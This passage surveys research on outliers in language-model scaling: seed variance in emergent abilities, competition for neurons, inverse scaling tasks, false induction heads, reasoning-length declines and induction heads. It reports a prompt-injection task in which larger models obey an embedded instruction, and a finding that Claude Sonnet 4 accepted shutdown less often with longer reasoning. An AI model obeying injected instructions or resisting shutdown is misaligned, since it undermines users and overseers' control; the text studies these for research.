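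Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and used them to forecast the scores of the other 30. On all four tasks the scores followed a smooth S-curve, and the forecasts for the stronger models were close. Forecasts from training compute had much larger errors. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, before some of the models later used to test them existed. That September they checked the curves against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves again predicted the scores well.

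They had to make the test harder for the two arithmetic tasks, because many models below the usual cutoff were already nearly perfect and there was little left to forecast. They lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value, about 2.1 × 10²² operations, and removed GSM8K from the predictors because its problems may include the same arithmetic. The new cutoff is close to the compute at which GPT-3 first managed three-digit sums, and by 2024 some models trained with less could evidently do them.

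These forecasts are good evidence that the four tasks are typical cases given a model's scores on other tests, but weaker evidence that nothing sudden happens as compute grows. MMLU, one of the predictors, is itself on the 2022 list. If MMLU and Persian questions both jumped at the same compute, a plot of one against the other could still be smooth. The forecasts also depend on including some models that have begun to improve. If every model in the fit scored at chance, many different S-curves would fit equally well, and nobody could tell where the rise would come.

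### Training the same model many times

Nearly all of these curves use only one training run at each size. To see how much runs differ, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds per size. In their main task, a model learns to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and is then tested on 40-digit numbers. They varied size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 models at each size.

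At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models could add the longer numbers, and others with the same design and training data failed almost completely. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result, which a single run will usually resemble, jumped from failure to success.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose each run either fails completely or succeeds completely, and the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises by 20 points at each step. A researcher with one run per size has about a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, with only failures before it and only successes after it, and about a 41% chance of seeing scores go up and down. Because the jump could fall between any two neighboring sizes, two careful researchers could report different thresholds.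 One could also report a threshold while the other reports erratic scores.

For a second task, which was to count upwards from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues picked out the most extreme sequences from 250 seeds per size. Performance jumped sharply in one sequence and improved in an almost straight line in another.

They also checked whether the exact-match metric had created the clusters. They took the highest loss on any answer token in each addition problem and averaged it over the problems. This measure is continuous, but it is more sensitive to a single wrong digit than an average over tokens. The runs still formed two clusters, so the metric doesn't explain the jump on this task, though the model size at which a single run jumps depends partly on chance.

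One change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No two-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, but some three-layer models did. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at a larger size, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a network has to be.

#### Larger models and their limits

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with about half a billion parameters. They gave its final attention layer and output layer new random values, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

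When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most runs scored close to 0% on MMLU. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better, which the 1.5-billion-parameter version did reliably with only 10%. For the 10% mixture, the runs' losses on MMLU also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Their ordinary training losses had one smooth peak, so the runs were not simply better or worse at everything.

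Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%, so a score near zero means the model isn't producing a valid answer letter. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether the model has learned the format of the test, which resembles the practice effect in the previous section. Few of the runs provide evidence about how suddenly models acquire the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

The resetting also leaves most of the network unchanged, so all 80 runs share the same lower layers and can't show how much full training runs would differ. The extra training did not restore the original model's MMLU score. The comparison covers two model sizes, and for the larger one the main text reports 80 runs per mixture but an appendix reports 20. The addition models were trained from scratch, but on a task where researchers already knew that results vary between seeds. Full-size language models may vary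 much less on the abilities in Wei and colleagues' list.

Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment lies between the two. They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one, and only the second is correct English. On sentences that distinguish the rules, the scores of three-layer models centred on about 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. A model that scores 0% has learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

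#### Seeds as cases

The prediction intervals described earlier work poorly when scores cluster. If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, a baseline that predicts the average of 50% is wrong by 50 points every time. But the standard deviation is also 50 points, so a 90% interval extends beyond both ends of the scale and no run counts as an outlier. Plotting the individual scores would reveal the problem.

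Researchers can also find unusually good pairs for comparison in the same clusters. Two runs of the same size with different seeds have the same architecture and training data, whereas a small model that fails and a large one that succeeds differ in every layer. Researchers could look for the mechanism directly by ablating the corresponding layers in a successful and a failed run. Zhao and colleagues measured only performance, so their study shows which runs to compare but not how they differ internally.

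### Competition for neurons

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism that would let large models learn tasks that small ones don't. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which the loss includes a term a / N^α that depends on the number of parameters N and a term b / D^β that depends on the number of training tokens D. As D grows without limit, the second term vanishes but the first remains. A small model should therefore have some loss that no amount of data removes, and they asked which tasks that loss comes from.

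They first studied a simple network that learns 32 tasks at once. It compresses an input of 1,024 numbers into N hidden ones, which play the part of neurons, and uses these to answer whichever task it receives. Each task depends on its own set of features in the input, some more important to the answer than others. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

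utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature contributes to its answer

For example, suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the data and the other 5%. In each, the features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four neurons uses them all for the common task. A fifth neuron goes to the rare task and removes about 61% of that task's error, which looks like a sudden improvement on that task. The change is hard to notice in the overall loss, which falls by only 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the first neuron.

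Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the 32 tasks. The networks learned the features in the predicted order, and training ten times longer didn't help the narrow ones. Every task was simple enough for any of the networks to learn, but the narrow networks failed at the rare tasks because of the other data they were trained on.

#### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

Training adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples, in a direction called the gradient. If a network has one neuron and two tasks, the gradients of the tasks pull the neuron in different directions. Let θ be the neuron's angle away from the common task and towards the rare one, and let η be the size of a training step. When θ is small, each batch from the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, so after G such batches it has shrunk to

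θ_G ≈ θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.01, about 82% of what the neuron learned from the rare task remains after 10 common batches, and about 13% after 100. If the next rare example comes after 100 common batches, the neuron has to learn the rare task almost from scratch. With two neurons, each can specialise in one task.

The common tasks also produce smaller gradients in a wider network. Huang and colleagues showed that the combined gradient of these tasks has size at most 2√(λ₁δ), where λ₁ is a constant set by the common tasks and δ is the error that remains on them. Once the network has enough neurons to do the common tasks well, δ is small, and the network can retain what it learns from a rare example until it sees the next one.

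They tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplying all the missed examples at once to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each set of examples and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they learned and improved over time. Longer gaps hurt the narrow networks far more, which forgetting would explain but a shortage of examples would not.

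#### The same test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted two artificial tasks. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model was given two of these tokens and had to predict a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, it had to predict the token whose number was their sum, starting again from 0 after 99. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model could not do well on them by memorising.

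Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples of them were rare, and these models also did well on unseen pairs. The model's loss on the comparison task was higher when the examples came in larger batches with longer gaps between them, although the total number of examples was the same.

For the comparison task, the researchers also found that the model had learned to arrange the 100 tokens along a line in its first layer, in order of their hidden numbers. When they replaced a token's position on this line with another token's, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time. The ordering was clearer in larger models and in models that had seen the task more often.

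The evidence that interference explains the difference is less complete. On the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text lined up with the direction that would improve performance on the task. A similarity of 0 means that ordinary text has no effect on the task. The similarity averaged almost 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. A positive similarity should help the task, so the average alone doesn't show that ordinary text undoes what the small model has learned. The wide spread fits interference better, since it means that unrelated text keeps changing the same neurons. Huang and colleagues also found that larger models retained more of the task between batches. A stronger test would be to remove the ordinary text's effect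 on those neurons in a small model and see whether it then learns the task.

### Whether the mechanism covers ordinary tasks

The utility rule applies to every task in the data. By this account, the same rule explains why a small model learns common tasks and misses rare ones, so the tasks that only large models learn have lower utility and need no special mechanism. A feature's importance matters as well as its task's frequency. In further experiments with the simple network, the rarest task was also the most complex, meaning that its importance was spread over more features. The network still learned that task's third feature before some of the less important features of more common, simpler tasks.

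Huang and colleagues included two naturally occurring tasks in their language-model experiments: completing "it has increased from" a given number "to" with a larger number, and adding two numbers below 100. They estimated how often each occurs in the training text, and found that the models learned the natural and artificial tasks in order of frequency. This supports extending the finding to ordinary tasks, but there are only two examples, and the frequencies are lower bounds because a search can't find every way of phrasing a sum. They did not trace the neurons for either natural task, and they left complexity out of the language-model tests because nobody has a good measure of it for natural tasks.

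Earlier MMLU results fit the account reasonably well. Zhao and colleagues' smaller Qwen model needed a larger share of practice questions than the bigger one before every run learned the format, as expected if the questions compete with news text for neurons. Fine-tuning on practice questions alone, which greatly lowered the MMLU threshold, temporarily removes this competition.

The 40-digit addition results are harder to explain this way. Zhao and colleagues trained those models on one task, so there were no common tasks to displace a rare one. The simple network also has a single best set of features for a given width, so the utility rule alone doesn't explain why some seeds succeed and others fail. The addition models may have learned one of two ways of adding that work equally well on short numbers, as the grammar models learned one of two rules. Huang and colleagues say that their account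 is incomplete, and that limits on what a small network can represent and how efficiently it uses data also matter.

Three-digit addition would be a good test because it was one of the abilities first described as emergent, and researchers can control how often sums appear in the training data. They could train small models on ordinary text with different numbers of sums added, using several random seeds for each number and scoring each digit separately. If competition for neurons caused the original threshold, more frequent sums should let smaller models learn to add, and spreading the same sums evenly through training should work better than grouping them into widely spaced batches.

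## Tasks on which larger models do worse

On a few tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. The baseline here is that larger models do better, a reasonable expectation because training loss falls steadily with scale. A task that departs from this baseline is a deviant case, and it may point to something that models mistakenly learn in training.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

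In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted a dataset of at least 300 questions, the scores of several sizes of GPT-3 on it, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded no second prize and no $100,000 grand prize, mainly because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in real use.

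*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the criteria, which included the strength of the trend, the importance and novelty of the task, and whether the trend appeared in different models. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3, so they could have picked questions that happened to suit its quirks. The organisers therefore also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. As recommended earlier for any large residual, this checked for the same effect in results that were not used to choose the case.

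A dataset that marks right answers as wrong will also appear to show inverse scaling, because better models will get lower scores on it. As a check on the answer keys, paid workers answered at least 50 questions from each winning task, and they agreed with the official answers 98% to 100% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four proposed causes.

| Proposed cause | What goes wrong | Winning tasks |
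|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | The model repeats what it learned in training instead of following the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection |
| Unwanted imitation | The model reproduces a mistake that is common in human writing | Modus Tollens |
| Distractor task | The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown |
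| Spurious few-shot | The model picks up a misleading pattern from correctly answered examples | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra |

In Memo Trap, for example, the prompt asks the model to end the phrase "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models tend to prefer "fonder". In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt gives ten examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then asks whether a bad bet that won was a good decision. Small models guess, while many larger ones answer that it was.

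These causes are hypotheses that McKenzie and colleagues inferred from the tasks and the scores, without examining the networks. The trend on Modus Tollens, a test of logical deduction, may have a simpler explanation. The correct answer to every question is "Yes", and most models score close to either 100% or 0%. If models shifted from generally preferring "Yes" to generally preferring "No", their scores would collapse in the same way without their reasoning getting any worse. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. A version with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers would show how much of the trend comes from worse logical reasoning.

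### A question with "not" in it

NeQA is the easiest winner to work through. Its authors took 300 questions from an existing multiple-choice test and inserted "not" after the word "is", which reverses the correct answer. One prompt asks:

> A beagle is not a type of _____?
> A. dog
> B. pigeon

The answer is B. Small models score about 50%, as they would by guessing. Many model families score below 50% once training compute exceeds roughly 10²² operations.

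The proposed explanation is that the larger models do the distractor task, which is to answer the question as if "not" weren't there. Suppose a model handles "not" correctly on a share t of the questions, overlooks it on a share d and so picks the wrong answer, and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = t + (1 − t − d) / 2 = 1/2 + (t − d) / 2

Three invented models show what this predicts.

| Model | Handles "not" (t) | Overlooks "not" (d) | Accuracy |
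|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Large | 0.7 | 0.2 | 75% |

The medium model has the lowest score even though it has learned more than the small one, which can't use the question format or hasn't learned what a beagle is. Accuracy alone also may not show what a model does, since a score of 50% could come from a model that always guesses or from one that handles "not" correctly half the time and ignores it the other half.

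If this account is right, the mechanism that answers ordinary questions also lowers the NeQA score. A model that always overlooked "not" and got 90% of the original questions right would get 10% of the altered ones right. NeQA would be a deviant case only because of how its questions are worded, and someone who examined the network's internals would find ordinary knowledge about dogs and a weak or missing step for negation. Testing each model on both versions of every question would be a simple first check. Wei and colleagues caution that measuring the distractor task separately is an imperfect test, because the two tasks may help as well as hinder each other.

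### Larger models and reversed trends

Wei and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in training, about four and a half times as many as any model in the contest. They kept the original prompts and scoring. Of the eleven tasks:

- four still showed inverse scaling (Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown)
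- six were U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then rose again
- one, Repetitive Algebra, simply improved with size

They suggest that medium-sized models do the distractor task and the largest ones ignore it, as in the invented example above, but they did not test this.

The count of six U-shaped tasks is generous, because any recovery at the largest size makes a trend U-shaped. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM still scored lower than the smallest. If we compare only the smallest and largest models, eight of the eleven tasks show inverse scaling.

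Whether a task looks like an outlier depends on which model sizes researchers test, and testing a wider range doesn't always make the task look more normal. In Prompt Injection, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences, one of which contains an instruction it should not obey. Small models can't even repeat the sentences. Models improve until about 10²¹ operations and then get worse, apparently because they become good enough at following instructions to obey the one they should ignore.

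| Largest model tested | Hindsight Neglect | Prompt Injection |
|---|---|---|
| About 10²¹ operations | Flat, near chance | Improves |
| About 5 × 10²³ operations | Falls below chance | Improves, then gets worse |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations (PaLM) | Falls, then recovers | Still gets worse |

The choice of baseline matters as much as the range. Research on emergent abilities usually extrapolates from smaller models, and by that baseline a steady fall in performance on Hindsight Neglect predicts a further fall. The contest models near the bottom of the curve are therefore typical cases, and PaLM's recovery is deviant. If the baseline is instead that larger models do better, the contest models are deviant and PaLM's recovery is a return to normal. A researcher using the first baseline would study PaLM 540B to find out what lets it ignore the distractor, while one using the second would study a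 medium-sized model to find out what misleads it.

Whether larger models do worse also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, the four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored almost 100% on Modus Tollens, and larger models did better than smaller ones on NeQA, Redefine, Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression. The examples were written by hand for each task, so these results show that the models can do the tasks when shown how, which is easier than doing them unaided.

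### Later models

OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra. OpenAI also reported that it scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect, where scores had fallen from one GPT-3 model to the next. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues note that a recovery at larger sizes fits two of their proposed causes, distractor tasks and misleading examples, because a more capable model can identify the intended task. It is less clear whether larger models should be less prone to repeating memorised text, because training rewards a model for reproducing such text accurately.

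More recent work has looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems, 4–11% of each benchmark, on which smaller open models beat larger ones. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The paper describes the effect as very large. But if researchers choose problems because small models did better on them, the gap on those problems will overstate the true difference, since small models will have done better on some of them by luck. Seeing the same direction in several model families makes pure luck less likely.

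*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) similarly compares smaller and larger models that take images as well as text. The smaller model did better in a minority of comparisons. Across 375 of these cases, its median net lead dropped from 8 to 0 when both models reasoned step by step before answering. The larger model moved ahead in 101 of the 375, and the smaller one kept a lead of at least 5 in 96.

Step-by-step reasoning probably helped the larger models, but some of this drop would happen anyway. The cases average about 178 questions each. If exactly one of two equally good models is right on each of 40 questions, and they otherwise score the same, the lead has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6 questions. A lead of 8 can easily be chance, and chance leads tend to shrink on a second test. The 96 cases that held up in both tests are therefore better candidates for close study than the full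 375.

### Copying wrong answers from the prompt

None of these studies examined the internal workings of a network. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) did so in *Overthinking the Truth*, for a related failure in which a model copies wrong answers from the examples in its prompt. They gave eleven language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a new item to label. The labels were all correct in one version of the prompt and consistently swapped in the other, so that every positive sentence was marked negative and vice versa.

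The most detailed results are for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With 40 examples, its average accuracy over 14 datasets was about 28 percentage points lower when the examples had wrong labels than when they had correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples pointed to, so it was copying the pattern and not just becoming confused.

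#### Reading out predictions layer by layer

Every layer of a transformer adds something to the list of activations at each position, and after the last layer the model converts this list into a score for every possible next token. Halawi and colleagues applied the same conversion after each earlier layer, a method known as the logit lens:

scores after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations after ℓ layers, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model normally uses only at the end. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. The method requires no extra training.

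In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy mostly kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones, so when the labels were wrong, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. The later layers count as outliers here because the baseline is that more layers of processing should improve the answer.

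They then removed different parts of GPT-J after layer 16. Besides its attention heads, each layer contains an MLP, which processes each position separately.

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the late attention heads had almost as much effect as removing the late layers, while removing the MLPs had very little. This is consistent with the wrong labels reaching the final prediction through heads that attend to the examples.

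#### Five heads

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues gave every head a score. It is high if, while the model labels a new item, the head attends to the labels of earlier items from the same class:

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

They calculated the scores on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, then disabled the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. Over the 14 real datasets, this reduced the gap between correct and wrong labels by 38.9% on average. Disabling five random heads barely helped. By rough arithmetic from the table above, removing every late head shrinks the gap by about 40%, so these five seem to account for most of what the late heads contribute. (The two averages are not calculated in quite the same way.)

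Halawi and colleagues also checked that the heads raise the scores of the wrong labels as well as attending to them. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04. Halawi and colleagues call the five heads false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue repeated sequences, which the next section covers.

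This is good evidence of a mechanism in GPT-J, because the heads were chosen on a toy task and tested on 14 separate datasets. The explanation is incomplete, since about 60% of the gap remained. The gap also shrank less when the examples had other kinds of error, by 31% for random labels and by 15% when only half the labels were wrong.

It is less clear that the mechanism is general. All eleven models did better with wrong labels when stopped early, but removing late attention heads gave mixed results. It raised accuracy with wrong labels from 42.0% to 46.1% in GPT2-XL and left it about the same in GPT-NeoX, at 44.4% compared with 45.2%. Halawi and colleagues disabled the five heads in GPT-J, the model with the most pronounced overthinking. Hertog describes this risk of a false positive, where a process found in an outlier may matter much less elsewhere.

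#### The same heads with correct examples

When Halawi and colleagues disabled the five heads on prompts with correct labels, accuracy fell by about 1.3 points on average. The change ranged from a loss of about nine points on one dataset to a gain of about six on another.

It is sensible for a head to copy the label of a similar example, because labels in a prompt are usually right. The name "false induction head" describes what such a head does when the labels are wrong, but the head doesn't need to distinguish true labels from false ones. Removing the five heads reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the datasets, apparently because the rest of the network could classify the items without much help from them. Where accuracy fell by several points, the heads were probably helping with classification. Attention patterns on prompts with correct labels would help confirm that the heads copy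 labels in the same way there.

Overthinking may also occur when the labels are correct. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping early still helped on most datasets in that case, but their averages for GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX show no clear gain, so any benefit with correct labels is small.

#### The link to model size

This study explains how one model copies errors, but not why larger models would copy them more. Halawi and colleagues found overthinking in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with no apparent effect of size, so overthinking is not an outlier by the size baseline.

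There is some evidence that model size affects how models copy mistakes in code. McKenzie and colleagues recount an earlier study of Codex, a programming model, in which larger versions wrote more correct code overall but lost more accuracy when the prompt contained subtle bugs. The task is typical if the outcome is accuracy on buggy prompts, which rises with size, but deviant if the outcome is the difference in accuracy between clean and buggy prompts, which also rises. Running the five-head ablation on several sizes of one model family would show whether stronger copying causes this difference to grow.

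Two of the contest tasks are natural next steps. Pattern Match Suppression asks a model to break an alternating pattern, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that induction heads keep the pattern going. If so, disabling those heads in a large model should raise its score. For the second task, prompt injection, Halawi and colleagues ran a preliminary test on GPT-NeoX by inserting an instruction to ignore the task into the prompts for eight classification datasets. Stopping at layer 20 gave better answers than running the whole model. This suggests that injected instructions, like wrong labels, make answers worse in the later layers, though it doesn't identify the components responsible.

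### Longer reasoning instead of larger models

Many newer models reason at length in writing before they answer, and more reasoning usually helps. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which it hurts. For each model, they plotted performance against the number of tokens it wrote while reasoning. They tested nine models that were current in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

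Performance declined little with longer reasoning on the tasks that won the Inverse Scaling Prize and on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so Gema and colleagues had to construct or pick out new tasks to find a larger decline. A task can therefore be an outlier for model size but typical for reasoning length, which suggests that different mechanisms are involved.

| Task | What the model must do | What happened with longer reasoning |
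|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Count two objects despite irrelevant numbers | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 changed little |
| Misleading Python | Count two objects despite irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved when told to reason longer |
| Grades Regression | Predict a student's grade from habits such as study time and sleep | Several models made larger errors, but solved examples in the prompt mostly prevented this |
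| Zebra Puzzles | Solve a logic puzzle with many clues | Mixed when researchers set the length; Opus 4, o3 and R1 all declined when the models did |

The counting questions are trivial. In one, you have an apple and an orange, and the model has to count the fruits despite some irrelevant probabilities in the prompt. Models often considered the simple answer in their written reasoning, then went back to the irrelevant numbers. Distractions from unrelated fields, such as philosophy, lowered accuracy by at most about two points, so a distraction has to look worth calculating to have a larger effect.

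The grades task shows most clearly what changes. Study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with the real grade. With no reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study hours. As its reasoning grew longer, they depended more on sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. These correlations describe the change in behaviour precisely, but neither they nor the written reasoning show which parts of the network cause it. Gema and colleagues did no ablations, and outsiders couldn't do them on the Claude or OpenAI models.

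#### Two ways to vary the length

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways, which gave results of different strength. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to reason, using a token budget or a setting such as "low" or "high". In the natural setup, they gave no budget, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

The natural setup often produced stronger declines. With five distractions in Misleading Math, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such drop in the controlled setup. Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences in question difficulty as the cause, but the errors may still cause the length, because an attempt that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish. On the zebra puzzles, the longest answers contained a lot of second-guessing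 and attempts to resolve contradictions, which could be either a cause or a result of the errors.

The controlled setup is closer to an experiment because the researchers choose the reasoning length. Claude Opus 4 still does worse on both counting tasks as reasoning gets longer, so longer reasoning seems to cause some errors. On zebra puzzles, Opus 4 improved with moderate reasoning, then got worse, then recovered. As with model size, a researcher who tested only part of that range could report a rise, a fall or a recovery.

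Gema and colleagues also tested nine models on 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes. On one set about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. They focused on this set because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. Fifteen sets and nine models give 135 trends to choose from, so a single clear one needs confirmation on new questions.

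#### Training against the decline

One follow-up suggests that the decline depends on how a model was trained. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), which studied models that answer questions about sound, found that an untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, gave erratic results. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

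Those chains of reasoning are far shorter than the thousands of tokens in Gema and colleagues' tests, so the same training might not prevent the decline in a model that reasons at length. But the comparison varies the training and keeps the task fixed, which most studies of inverse scaling can't do. It shows that longer reasoning need not cause a decline on this task.

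## The bump in the training curve that led to induction heads

A single training run can also contain an outlier. A language model's loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described a short stretch early in training where the loss falls faster again, leaving a small bump in the loss curve. It was the only place where the curve stopped flattening, and it appeared in every model they studied that had more than one layer.

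One-layer models provide a second baseline. They never show the bump, and the loss curves of small models with more layers first separate from the one-layer curve there. The bump is therefore an outlier relative to both a smooth curve and a simpler network. It is also a promising outlier to study, because the loss averages over many thousands of tokens, so a change has to affect a lot of text to be visible.

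### Better use of earlier text

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, looked for other changes in the same period. They measured in-context learning, which here means how much better a model predicts text when it has more earlier text to draw on:

in-context score = (loss on the 50th token) − (loss on the 500th token)

Before the bump, the score was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). After it, the score was about 0.4, so the model gave a typical 500th token about 1.5 times the probability of a typical 50th token. The change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the smallest models. The score then stayed almost constant for the rest of training and was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

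On a passage from *Harry Potter*, most of the changes involved repetition. The models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared once. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Attention heads that repeat earlier sequences in this way, called induction heads, formed in the same period. Some of the same researchers had already discovered them in 2021 by taking apart a two-layer model. The bump led instead to a much broader claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

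### How an induction head works

Suppose the text contains token A, then token B, and later A again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. It needs the help of a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

1. At B, the previous-token head attends to the token before it and adds a record of A to B's activations.
2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
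3. The induction head copies B forward, which raises B's score as the next token.

The induction head can't do this alone, because B's activations contain no information about A until the previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds it. So an ordinary one-layer model can't form induction heads.

The method works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated once, where knowledge of language doesn't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score.

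Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a replication in a comment published with the paper. His team replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions in two-layer models. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of what the previous-token head contributed. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule recovered about 65%, and a version that also matched on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The description above therefore explains most of what the induction head does, but leaves about a quarter of its contribution unexplained.

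### Evidence that the heads cause the jump

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, with one training run each, and made six arguments of very different strength.

| Evidence | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | All sizes above one layer | Correlational |
| A design that makes induction heads easier to form brings the jump forward | One and two layers | Experimental |
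| Removing induction heads lowers the in-context score | Small models | Causal |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | 13 billion parameters | Selected examples |
| The parameters of the heads implement the copying rule | Small models without MLPs | Mechanistic |
| Small and large models change in similar ways | All sizes | Analogy |

The design change is an elegant test. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing the current position with a "key" computed at each earlier position. In the modified models, the key at position j also included the key from the position before:

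new key at j = m × key at j + (1 − m) × key at (j − 1)

Each head learned its own m, between 0 and 1. With this change, one layer is enough for an induction head, because the key at B can contain information about A. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

The result also weakens two other explanations. The learning-rate schedule alone can't set the timing of the jump, because the modified models followed the same schedule and changed at a different time. The schedule was a candidate because the learning rate in the small models was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the jump. The second explanation is that heads in different layers learn to work together at this point, and that induction heads are only one product of that. A one-layer model showed the jump once its keys were modified,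 which is evidence against this explanation in small models. It remains open for larger models, which have room for many other combinations of heads.

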